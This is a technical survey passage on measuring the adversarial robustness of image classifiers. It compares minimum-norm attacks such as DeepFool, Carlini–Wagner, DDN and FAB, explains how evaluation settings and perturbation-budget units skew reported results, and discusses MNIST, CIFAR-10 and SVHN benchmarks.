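PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so a tester who wants robust accuracy at five budgets normally runs it five times. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget size.

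### DeepFool

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. If the margin m_j, the correct class's logit minus that of wrong class j, were linear, the distance to the boundary with class j would be

$$d_j = \frac{m_j(x)}{\|\nabla m_j(x)\|_2}.$$

The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient for every wrong class.
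2. Pick the class with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Move straight to the estimated boundary and slightly past it.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and let a and b be the changes to them. Suppose the margins over two wrong classes are

$$m_A = 0.3 - a - 5b^2, \qquad m_B = 0.2 - 0.3a - 0.4b .$$

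At the original image, the margin over A is 0.3 and the margin over B is 0.2. The gradient of m_A is (−1, 0), with length 1, so the estimated distance to A is 0.3. The gradient of m_B is (−0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5, so the estimated distance to B is 0.4. DeepFool therefore moves towards A, even though the margin over B is smaller, and reaches the boundary in one step by raising the first pixel by 0.3.

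The true minimum is shorter. Because the boundary with A curves, the change a = 0.1, b = 0.2 also reaches it, with a length of √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.224. DeepFool has overestimated the distance by 34%, and it stops there because the label has changed. When it needs several steps, it can also go wrong because each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current point, and that boundary may not be near the original image. Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as a quick way to get a perturbation of average quality, and it was designed for speed.

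### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner put the length of the perturbation into the quantity being minimised. They started from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, to find the shortest change that gives the image a chosen label t. Standard optimisers cannot handle the condition on the label directly, so they replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

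Z_i is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, the penalty f is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero once the target's logit is the highest. After that, the attack only has to reduce the length of δ. For an untargeted attack, f instead compares the logit of the correct class with the highest logit among the other classes.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on MNIST with random target classes. With the change of variable described below, this margin loss gave a mean distance of 3.47 and a loss based on cross-entropy gave 4.35, both with 100% success. Three other candidates succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts. Cross-entropy does badly because its gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows on the way to the boundary, from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ on average. A constant c large enough to start the search is then roughly half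 a million times too large near the boundary, where it makes the loss far outweigh the length term.

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, since it changes the point they were about to continue from. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched over a new variable w, with

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image and the attack can use any optimiser. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, because it converged fastest.

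The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to producing a wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation short. In the four-pixel example, c = 0.06 gives a perturbation of length 0.082, which is only halfway to the boundary. Any c from 0.12 upwards gives 0.164, which reaches it. On a real network, a large c leads to longer perturbations, because the first steps move towards any wrong label regardless of length. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. After each full run of the optimisation, it lowers c if the run succeeded and raises it if the run failed, and it keeps the shortest successful perturbation. On MNIST, a c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and a c above 1 always succeeded but with longer perturbations.

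The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue past the boundary until the target's logit leads by κ. This lengthens the perturbation, so anyone measuring distances should set κ to 0. A larger κ is useful for making adversarial examples on one network that also fool another.

### How the attack broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, which softens the outputs that a second network learns from. The second network also trains with its logits divided by T, but T is set to 1 when it makes predictions.

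This last change explains much of the apparent robustness. To give confident answers during training with T = 100, for example, the network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual. Without the division by T, a typical logit lead of 5 becomes 500, and the softmax gives the other class a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged, even though the decision boundary may not have moved.

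The original tests of distillation were exposed to this problem because the defence's developers had changed an existing attack to use softmax outputs instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner discovered the change and confirmed it with them. The 0.5% success rate in those tests therefore came partly from the choice of attack. The margin loss uses the logits, where a lead of 500 still has a useful gradient, and the search over c compensates for the logits' size. Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, for L2, L∞ and the number of changed pixels, each succeeded on 100% of the images.

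A 100% success rate is weak evidence against a defence by itself when the attack has no limit on the size of its changes. Rony and colleagues later ran the L2 attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and also succeeded on every image, but the median distance was 0.61, compared with 0.13 for an undefended network. The case against distillation therefore depends on the size of the changes, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds little security over an ordinary network. They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples with a high κ on an undefended network.

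### Three faster attacks

The search over c is expensive. With nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, the Carlini–Wagner attack computed about 54,000 gradients per image on Rony and colleagues' MNIST network. They designed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) to do without c. It keeps a current length ε, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to length α, and add it to the perturbation.
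2. If the current image already fools the model, reduce ε by 5%. If not, increase ε by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels.

The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and its length, ε, depends only on whether the last attempt worked. Near the boundary, ε alternately rises and falls while the direction keeps improving. At the end, the attack returns the shortest successful perturbation. The 5% step was chosen deliberately, because 100 reductions in a row take ε from 1 to about 0.006, which is short enough to find an image that is misclassified when one pixel changes by 1/255.

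With 100 gradients, DDN reached a mean L2 distance of 1.46 on MNIST, against 1.40 for the full Carlini–Wagner attack. DDN took 1.5 seconds for 1,000 images, while Carlini–Wagner took 857 seconds. On CIFAR-10, DDN did slightly better than Carlini–Wagner, with a mean distance of 0.150 against 0.154.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) uses the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, it raises and lowers ε by percentages that shrink over time, which damps the oscillation. FMN also treats ε as an upper limit on the perturbation's length, whereas DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly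 that length. In L2, the two attacks perform about equally well.

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) improves on DeepFool. At each step it linearises the nearest decision boundary and finds the points on this linear approximation closest to the current image and to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two points, with a small extra step across the boundary. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues, so later examples tend to be closer to it. The attack ends with a short search along the line to the original image. FAB-10 and FAB-100 are the same attack run from 10 and 100 starting points.

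### Settings that weaken an attack

A tester can run a strong attack badly, and the model will then look more robust than it is.

**Iterations and search steps.** Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 iterations and tuned its other settings for that limit. On an undefended MNIST network, the median distance was 1.64 with a single fixed c and 1.74 with four search steps of 25 iterations, compared with 1.41 for the full attack. The limit did more harm against the most difficult target class for each image, where the fixed-c version succeeded on 31.7% of images and the full attack on all of them. Their mean distances were still close, at 2.61 and 2.54, because the mean covered only successful attacks. Reporting the mean alone would therefore hide the weaker version's failure on two thirds of the images.

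The best constant c for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. A search that starts with a low c and takes only a few steps may never reach a value that works. The tester would then count failed attacks as robustness, and this error would favour the defended model over the undefended one.

Pintor and colleagues ran each attack with several settings and compared using the best setting for each image with using one setting for the whole dataset. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the single setting raised the median distance from 0.67 to 0.86 for Carlini–Wagner and from 0.66 to 0.77 for FAB, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN. On an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, the median distance rose from 2.97 to 16.30 for FAB and from 0.79 to 1.15 for DDN. Attacks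 with fewer sensitive settings are safer for testers who will not tune them.

**Step size and the scale of the logits.** Croce and Hein give an example in L∞, but the mechanism also applies to L2. They attacked a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits at ε = 8/255, and PGD on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%. They then divided all the logits by a million, which changes no predictions, and PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and to 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling, because multiplying the logits by a constant scales the margin and its gradient equally and so does not change the estimated distance.

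**Restarts.** In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts exactly at the image and follows the gradient of m_A changes only the first pixel and ends at distance 0.3. If it starts with the second pixel slightly altered, the gradient also has a component along that pixel, and FAB can then move along the curve to the point at 0.224. The benefit of restarts depends on the network. On an L∞-trained MNIST network at an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy under FAB was 47.0% with one start, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with a hundred. On an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.5, accuracy with the same numbers of starts was 48.4%, 48.2% and 48.0%.

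### Several attacks on the same models

Croce and Hein ran six L2 attacks on the same six networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used one network with ordinary training, one adversarially trained for L∞ and one for L2. They chose five budgets per network so that accuracy would fall from near its clean value towards zero. On MNIST, the budgets ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 for the ordinary network and from 1 to 3 for the adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 for the ordinary network and from 0.25 to 1.25 for the adversarially trained ones. Each average below covers all 30 combinations of network and budget, or 25 when the L∞-trained MNIST network is excluded, on the first 500 test images.

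| Attack | Average robust accuracy, six networks | Without the L∞-trained MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 49.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.1% | 40.9% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| Linear Region Attack | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| FAB-10 | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| FAB-100 | 35.6% | 39.6% |

Every row uses the same networks, so a lower figure is closer to the true value. The Linear Region Attack is an earlier, slower method from the same group. Excluding the one MNIST network shrinks Carlini–Wagner's gap to FAB-100 from 9.5 points to 1.3. DeepFool's gap shrinks from 20.5 points to 9.6, so it is weak on other networks too.

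These averages are useful for ranking attacks, but they are not the robust accuracy of any network, and they depend heavily on which networks and budgets went into them. Individual results vary much more:

| Network and L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 1.5 | 19.8% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained, 1.5 | 93.0% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 12.2% |
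| MNIST, L∞-trained, 2 | 91.6% | 64.4% | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, L2-trained, 2 | 79.0% | 70.6% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained, 0.5 | 53.0% | 48.4% | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 0.5 | 53.8% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 1.25 | 22.4% | 11.4% | 31.2% | 11.4% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.5, the three stronger attacks give accuracies within 0.8 points of each other, a difference of four images out of 500. At a budget of 1.25 on the L2-trained network, PGD overstates accuracy by almost 20 points, even though Croce and Hein had tuned its step size and given it 100 restarts. The choice of attack matters most on the L∞-trained MNIST network, which masks its gradients against L2 attacks. At a budget of 2, its measured accuracy ranges from 0.2% to 91.6%, depending on the attack.

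The choice of attack can also reverse the order of two defences. Rony and colleagues compared an L∞-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues with one of their own, which they had trained on DDN examples. At an L2 budget of 1.5, DeepFool put Mądry and colleagues' network slightly ahead, at 93.1% against 92.7%, and its mean distances were 4.96 and 3.94. Under Carlini–Wagner the accuracies were 73.0% and 88.0%, and the mean distances 2.08 and 2.52. A tester with only DeepFool would have preferred the less robust network. (Mądry and colleagues had not trained theirs for L2, so the contest says little about the two training methods.)

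Even an undefended network can appear robust if the attack is weak. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool, 0.2% under Carlini–Wagner and 0.1% under DDN.

### Which attacks rank best

Most comparisons of L2 attacks come from papers that introduce a new attack, and these comparisons use different models and amounts of computing time. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 42 implementations of L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks under the same rules. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, so that every attack produced a distance.

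They scored each attack against an ideal one that takes, for every image, the shortest perturbation any of the attacks found. Let ρ be clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* the areas under the accuracy–budget curves of the tested and the ideal attack, up to ε₀. The score, called optimality, is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

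With ρ = 0.8, ε₀ = 2, A* = 0.6 and A = 0.7, it would be 0.9 / 1.0 = 90%. The table shows one implementation of each attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and PDGD is another gradient-based minimum-norm attack.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
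| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| APGD, targeted | 98.9% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| PDGD | 97.9% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
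| DeepFool | 67.2% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| One-step L2 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 36.0% | 37.9% |

The first five rows are the benchmark's top five L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and their scores are too close for their order to mean much. In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues still list DDN and APGD among the few attacks that consistently do best. Some of the people who built the benchmark had also designed DDN and FMN, but Croce and Hein's APGD scored equally well.

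FAB's position again depends on a single network. It is close to the leaders on four of the five networks but fails almost completely on the fifth, which has obfuscated gradients, a design that makes gradients unreliable. In Croce and Hein's comparison, a different network had put FAB far ahead. Carlini–Wagner is at a disadvantage because its usual settings need tens of thousands of iterations, and the benchmark limited the whole search over c to 2,000 passes. Some implementations of the same attack also scored far below others, so an attack's name alone does not identify what a tester ran.

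Nearly all the best attacks use only the direction of the gradient, not its size, and shorten their steps as they go. None matched the ideal attack on every network, so it is worth running several and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image. The gain depends on which attacks are included. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at a budget of 1.5, Rony and colleagues lowered accuracy to 67.3% by combining DDN, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, compared with 69.9% for the best single attack. FAB-100 later lowered accuracy to 12.2% at the same budget on a network from the same public release.

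## How large should the perturbation be, and in what units?

The perturbation budget can change a result as much as the choice of attack does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Its summary lists adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method, cascade adversarial training, at 15%. This 32-point gap understates the difference, because the first figure is for an L∞ budget of 0.031 and the second is for 0.015. At 0.015, Mądry-style training kept more than 70% accuracy, so the gap at equal budgets is more than 50 points.

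### Budgets in common use

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of defences with fixed CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. They set up no leaderboard for MNIST or SVHN, so testers have more freedom to choose budgets on those datasets. Some testers use a range of budgets instead of one. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, attacked MNIST networks at 41 L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and CIFAR-10 networks at 35 from 0 to 17/255.

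The table lists common single values on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Its fourth and fifth columns ignore clipping to the valid pixel range, except that no value can change by more than 1.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Longest possible L2 change | Largest change to one value | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.25 | 7.0 | 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues |
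| MNIST | L2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Rony and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues |
| SVHN | L∞ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| SVHN | L∞ | 12/255 | 2.61 | 12/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the large MNIST budgets in a footnote. They explained that MNIST images are essentially binary, since each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink". They therefore expected a classifier to handle perturbations within a range of width 0.5, or up to 0.25 in either direction, and noted that people read such images without difficulty. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) mentions a suggestion that 0.3 is the highest value at which an FGSM attack might go undetected.

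The CIFAR-10 values are based more on habit. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, on the understanding that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. They also describe how researchers came to test new L∞ attacks on the same few public networks, including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Mądry and colleagues had released as a public challenge. Repeated use of these networks probably did more to settle the budgets than any measurement of what people can see.

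*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls a budget of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise almost all the images that AutoAttack alters at that budget, while other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. This is a fair objection if 8/255 is meant to model a stealthy attacker, but it has less force if the aim is only to keep the true label unchanged. A detector is also a defence, and attackers can try to evade it. Athalye and colleagues found that one detection method missed adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even though their attack was not designed to evade the detector.

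### Converting between the norms

For an image with n values, the L∞ and L2 norms of any perturbation satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

For an image with n values, an L∞ budget of ε allows an L2 length of up to ε√n. A perturbation reaches this maximum when it changes every value by ε, as under FGSM. On MNIST √n is 28, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN √n is about 55.4, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

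Clipping shortens perturbations in practice, especially on MNIST, where most of the background is exactly 0 and cannot get darker. Suppose FGSM at ε = 0.3 would darken 300 such pixels, which clipping leaves at 0, and changes the other 484 by the full amount. The L2 length is then 0.3 × √484 = 6.6, compared with 8.4 without clipping.

On CIFAR-10, the standard budgets of L2 0.5 and L∞ 8/255 overlap, but neither contains the other, so robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within the other. A network that is robust to every L2 change up to 0.5 is guaranteed to be robust only to L∞ changes up to 2.3/255. To guarantee robustness up to L∞ 8/255, it would need to withstand every L2 change up to 1.74. Robustness to every L∞ change up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to L2 changes up to 8/255, or 0.031.

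Whether an L∞ limit of 8/255 is a harder threat than an L2 limit of 0.5 depends on the classifier, even though the largest perturbation the L∞ limit allows has an L2 norm of 1.74, three and a half times 0.5. Suppose a linear classifier's score depends on k of the 3,072 input values, all with weights of size m. The L∞ attacker can shift the score by (8/255)km, and the L2 attacker by 0.5√k·m. The two are equal when √k = 0.5 × 255/8 ≈ 15.9, or k ≈ 254. If the classifier uses all 3,072 values, the L∞ attacker can shift the score 3.5 times as far, but if it uses only 50, the L2 attacker can shift it more than twice as far by concentrating the whole change on those 50.

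Neural networks can show the same reversal. An MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, which allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.4. Yet an L2 attack with a budget of only 1.5 reduced the accuracy of a network from the same public release to 12.2%. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets an attacker change nine pixels by 0.5 each, which the L∞ budget forbids.

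### One symbol, several scales

Papers often give ε without a scale, so readers usually have to work out whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is the same as 8/255 on the second. Even the testing guide by Carlini and colleagues mixes the two when it recommends "a step size of 1" for attacks with a budget of 8/255. They presumably mean 1/255, because a step of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would be about 32 times the budget.

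Some networks convert pixels to yet another range. In their best-known illustration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007. They describe this as one step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same step is 0.0039.

Rounding causes a smaller discrepancy. Athalye and colleagues write 0.031 for 8/256, which is slightly less than 8/255 = 0.0314. The difference hardly affects an attack that works with fractional pixel values. But if the altered image has to be saved in 8 bits, a strict limit of 0.031 permits a change of only seven brightness levels.

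**Standardised inputs.** Many CIFAR-10 networks receive pixel values after subtraction of a mean and division by a standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25, which is close to the true figures for CIFAR-10. The network's input is then

$$x' = \frac{x - 0.5}{0.25}.$$

If a tester applies ε = 8/255 to the standardised input x′, the pixels change by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255. The defence is then tested at a quarter of the stated budget, and its robust accuracy will probably look much too high. The correct budget in standardised units is 32/255, about 0.125. When the colour channels have different standard deviations, each needs its own L∞ limit, and an L2 budget can't be converted exactly to a single number.

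Clipping can go wrong in the opposite direction. Valid values of x′ run from −2 to 2, but an attack designed for ordinary pixels may clip them to between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.2 becomes −1.2 after standardisation, and clipping raises it to 0, which corresponds to a pixel of 0.5. The pixel has then changed by 0.3, almost ten times the budget, before the attack has taken a step, and accuracy would fall because the clipping damaged the images. An attack that does not clip at all can also produce invalid images, for example by making a black pixel darker than black.

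Khan and colleagues avoid these errors by converting the input back to pixel values before the attack. They enforce the budget and the 0-to-1 range in pixel units, then standardise the result and pass it to the network.

The 2014 FGSM result on CIFAR-10 used ε = 0.1 on images that Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If the preprocessing only stretched the pixel values, from a standard deviation of about 0.25, an ε of 0.1 would correspond to 0.05 on the original pixel scale, or 13/255. But preprocessing in that period often also mixed neighbouring pixels to remove correlations between them, in which case no single pixel budget would correspond to 0.1. The result is therefore hard to compare with any test at 8/255.

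**Normalised L2.** Athalye and colleagues list an L2 budget of 0.005 for Defense-GAN, an MNIST defence that replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network. They describe the unit as root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels. They give one MNIST distance both in this unit, as 0.0019, and as an ordinary L2 length, 1.45. Since 1.45 / 784 is 0.00185, they divided the length by 784, so 0.005 stands for a length of about 3.9, more than twice the usual MNIST budget of 1.5. If the description were read as dividing by √784, the budget would be a length of only 0.14.

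For a defence tested on ImageNet, their summary lists an L2 distance of 0.005, but the text gives the budget as 0.05 root-mean-square and 0.01 under the normalisation the defence's developers used.

Zantedeschi and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image. The ratio was 0.202 for an undefended network and 0.440 for one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. For a digit with an L2 norm of 9, these ratios correspond to changes of about 1.8 and 4.0. They found the perturbations by repeating small FGSM steps until the label changed, which need not give the smallest L2 change. In *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks”* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed the defence on every image with changes only slightly larger than usual. The doubled distance was therefore largely due to an attack that missed smaller changes.

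### The Parseval evaluation

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), one of the few early defence papers to cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN together, states its perturbation budgets in decibels. Its defence is meant to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. It keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthogonal and of fixed length, and it replaces the usual sum with a weighted average where several branches of the network meet. In the table below, "Orthogonality only" means the version without the weighted averages.

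They attacked the networks with the L∞ form of FGSM and reported the strength of the attack as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

At an SNR of 40 the image is 100 times as long as the perturbation, and at 20 it is 10 times as long. A higher number thus means a weaker attack. The table's headings nevertheless use the symbol ε for this ratio, so that "ε ≈ 50" is an easier test than "ε ≈ 33". These are the accuracies for their convolutional networks:

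| Dataset and training | Network | Clean | SNR 50 | SNR 45 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Standard | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| | Orthogonality only | 95.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% | 78.8% | 61.4% |
| | Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Standard | 95.5% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| | Orthogonality only | 95.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
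| | Parseval | 96.1% | 92.5% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| SVHN, ordinary | Standard | 98.4% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.1% |
| | Orthogonality only | 97.9% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| | Parseval | 98.1% | 97.9% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 88.5% |

The MNIST results are for networks with four fully connected hidden layers and appear only in a graph. Parseval networks did better than networks with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and combining Parseval and adversarial training did best.

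Converting the ratios to pixel budgets takes one assumption. FGSM changes every value by ε, so before clipping the perturbation has length ε√n. Write the length of the image as r√n, where r is the root mean square of its values. The √n cancels, which leaves

$$\varepsilon = r \times 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}.$$

For SVHN, Cisse and colleagues preprocessed the images only by dividing the pixels by 255. With r = 0.5, a plausible brightness for such photographs, an SNR of 33 gives ε = 0.5 × 0.0224 = 0.011, or 2.9/255. The Parseval network's 88.5% is therefore its accuracy under FGSM at roughly 3/255. By the same formula, an SNR of 40 is about 1.3/255 and an SNR of 50 is about 0.4/255, which saving the image in 8 bits would remove. A budget of 8/255 would be an SNR of about 24, a much stronger attack than any in the table.

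The CIFAR-10 entries are harder to convert because the inputs to those networks were standardised, and the formula doesn't specify whether x is the original or the standardised image. If x is the original image, an SNR of 33 is again about 3/255. If x is the standardised image, r is about 1 and ε is 0.022 in standardised units, which is only 1.4/255 in pixels. The units are also unclear for the adversarial training, which drew perturbation sizes from a normal distribution with "standard deviation 2", presumably on the 0-to-255 scale.

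The results support a modest claim. On SVHN, the gains over the standard network under attack never exceed 1.2 percentage points, and the standard network has the highest clean accuracy, contrary to the text's claim that Parseval networks have better clean accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the full Parseval network leads the standard network by 5 points at an SNR of 40 but by only 2 at 33. The orthogonality-only version is 2 points ahead of the standard network at 40 and almost 6 behind it at 33, so which of those two looks more robust depends on the perturbation budget. With adversarial training, all three networks are within 1.4 points of each other at every attack strength. However, both the training and the test used one-step attacks, so some of the benefit of adversarial training may be gradient masking.

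Cisse and colleagues also give an L2 version of the one-step attack, x + ε∇L, but they don't divide the gradient by its length, so the step has length ε‖∇L‖₂ rather than ε. If the gradient at an image has length 0.01, a nominal budget of 0.5 changes the image by 0.005. This did not affect the table, which uses only the L∞ attack. In an L2 test, though, the formula would favour any defence that shrinks gradients, and Parseval networks are designed to limit how fast their outputs change.

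### How large is too large?

As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every pixel mid-grey. All images then become identical, so the classifier must give them the same label, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Zantedeschi and colleagues plotted MNIST accuracy under FGSM for ε up to 1. The right-hand half of that graph does not measure robustness, because any accuracy there above the share of the most common class means the attack failed.

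L2 budgets have a limit too. Turning an MNIST digit grey takes an L2 change of at most 0.5 × 28 = 14, but a much smaller change can turn it into a different digit. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so an accurate classifier cannot have a median robustness above 9. The median of 16.30 that a poorly tuned version of the FAB attack gave on one MNIST network must therefore be an overestimate.

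The limit is lower than 9. Suppose images of a 4 and a 9 are an L2 distance of 8 apart. The image halfway between them is at distance 4 from both, and the classifier must give it a single label. An attacker with a budget of 4 can reach that image from either original, so the classifier is not robust on at least one of them. The usual MNIST budget of 1.5 is well below 4.

Images usually become hard to recognise well before these limits. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. Khan and colleagues judge that a person would probably still classify CIFAR-10 images correctly at their largest budget, 17/255 (0.067). By these judgements, the limit of recognition for CIFAR-10 is between 0.067 and 0.2, so 8/255 (0.031) is less than half the limit.

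## Do results on MNIST carry over to CIFAR-10 and SVHN?

With PGD training, Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget about a tenth as large. CIFAR-10 is harder even without an attacker, but a peculiarity of MNIST images also makes large L∞ perturbations easy to remove.

### Nearly binary pixels

In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5, before the image reaches the network. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, but rounding undoes both changes. Only a grey pixel can cross the threshold. For example, the attacker can lower a pixel at the edge of a stroke from 0.6 to 0.3,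 which rounds to 0 instead of 1. The attacker therefore controls at most about 47 of the 784 values that the network receives.

Tramèr and colleagues put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network with no adversarial training. Its error rate under an iterated version of FGSM was at most 11.4%, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' network. Rounding is much less useful on CIFAR-10, where it would discard most of the colour and shading. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could also change which way any value between about 0.47 and 0.53 is rounded.

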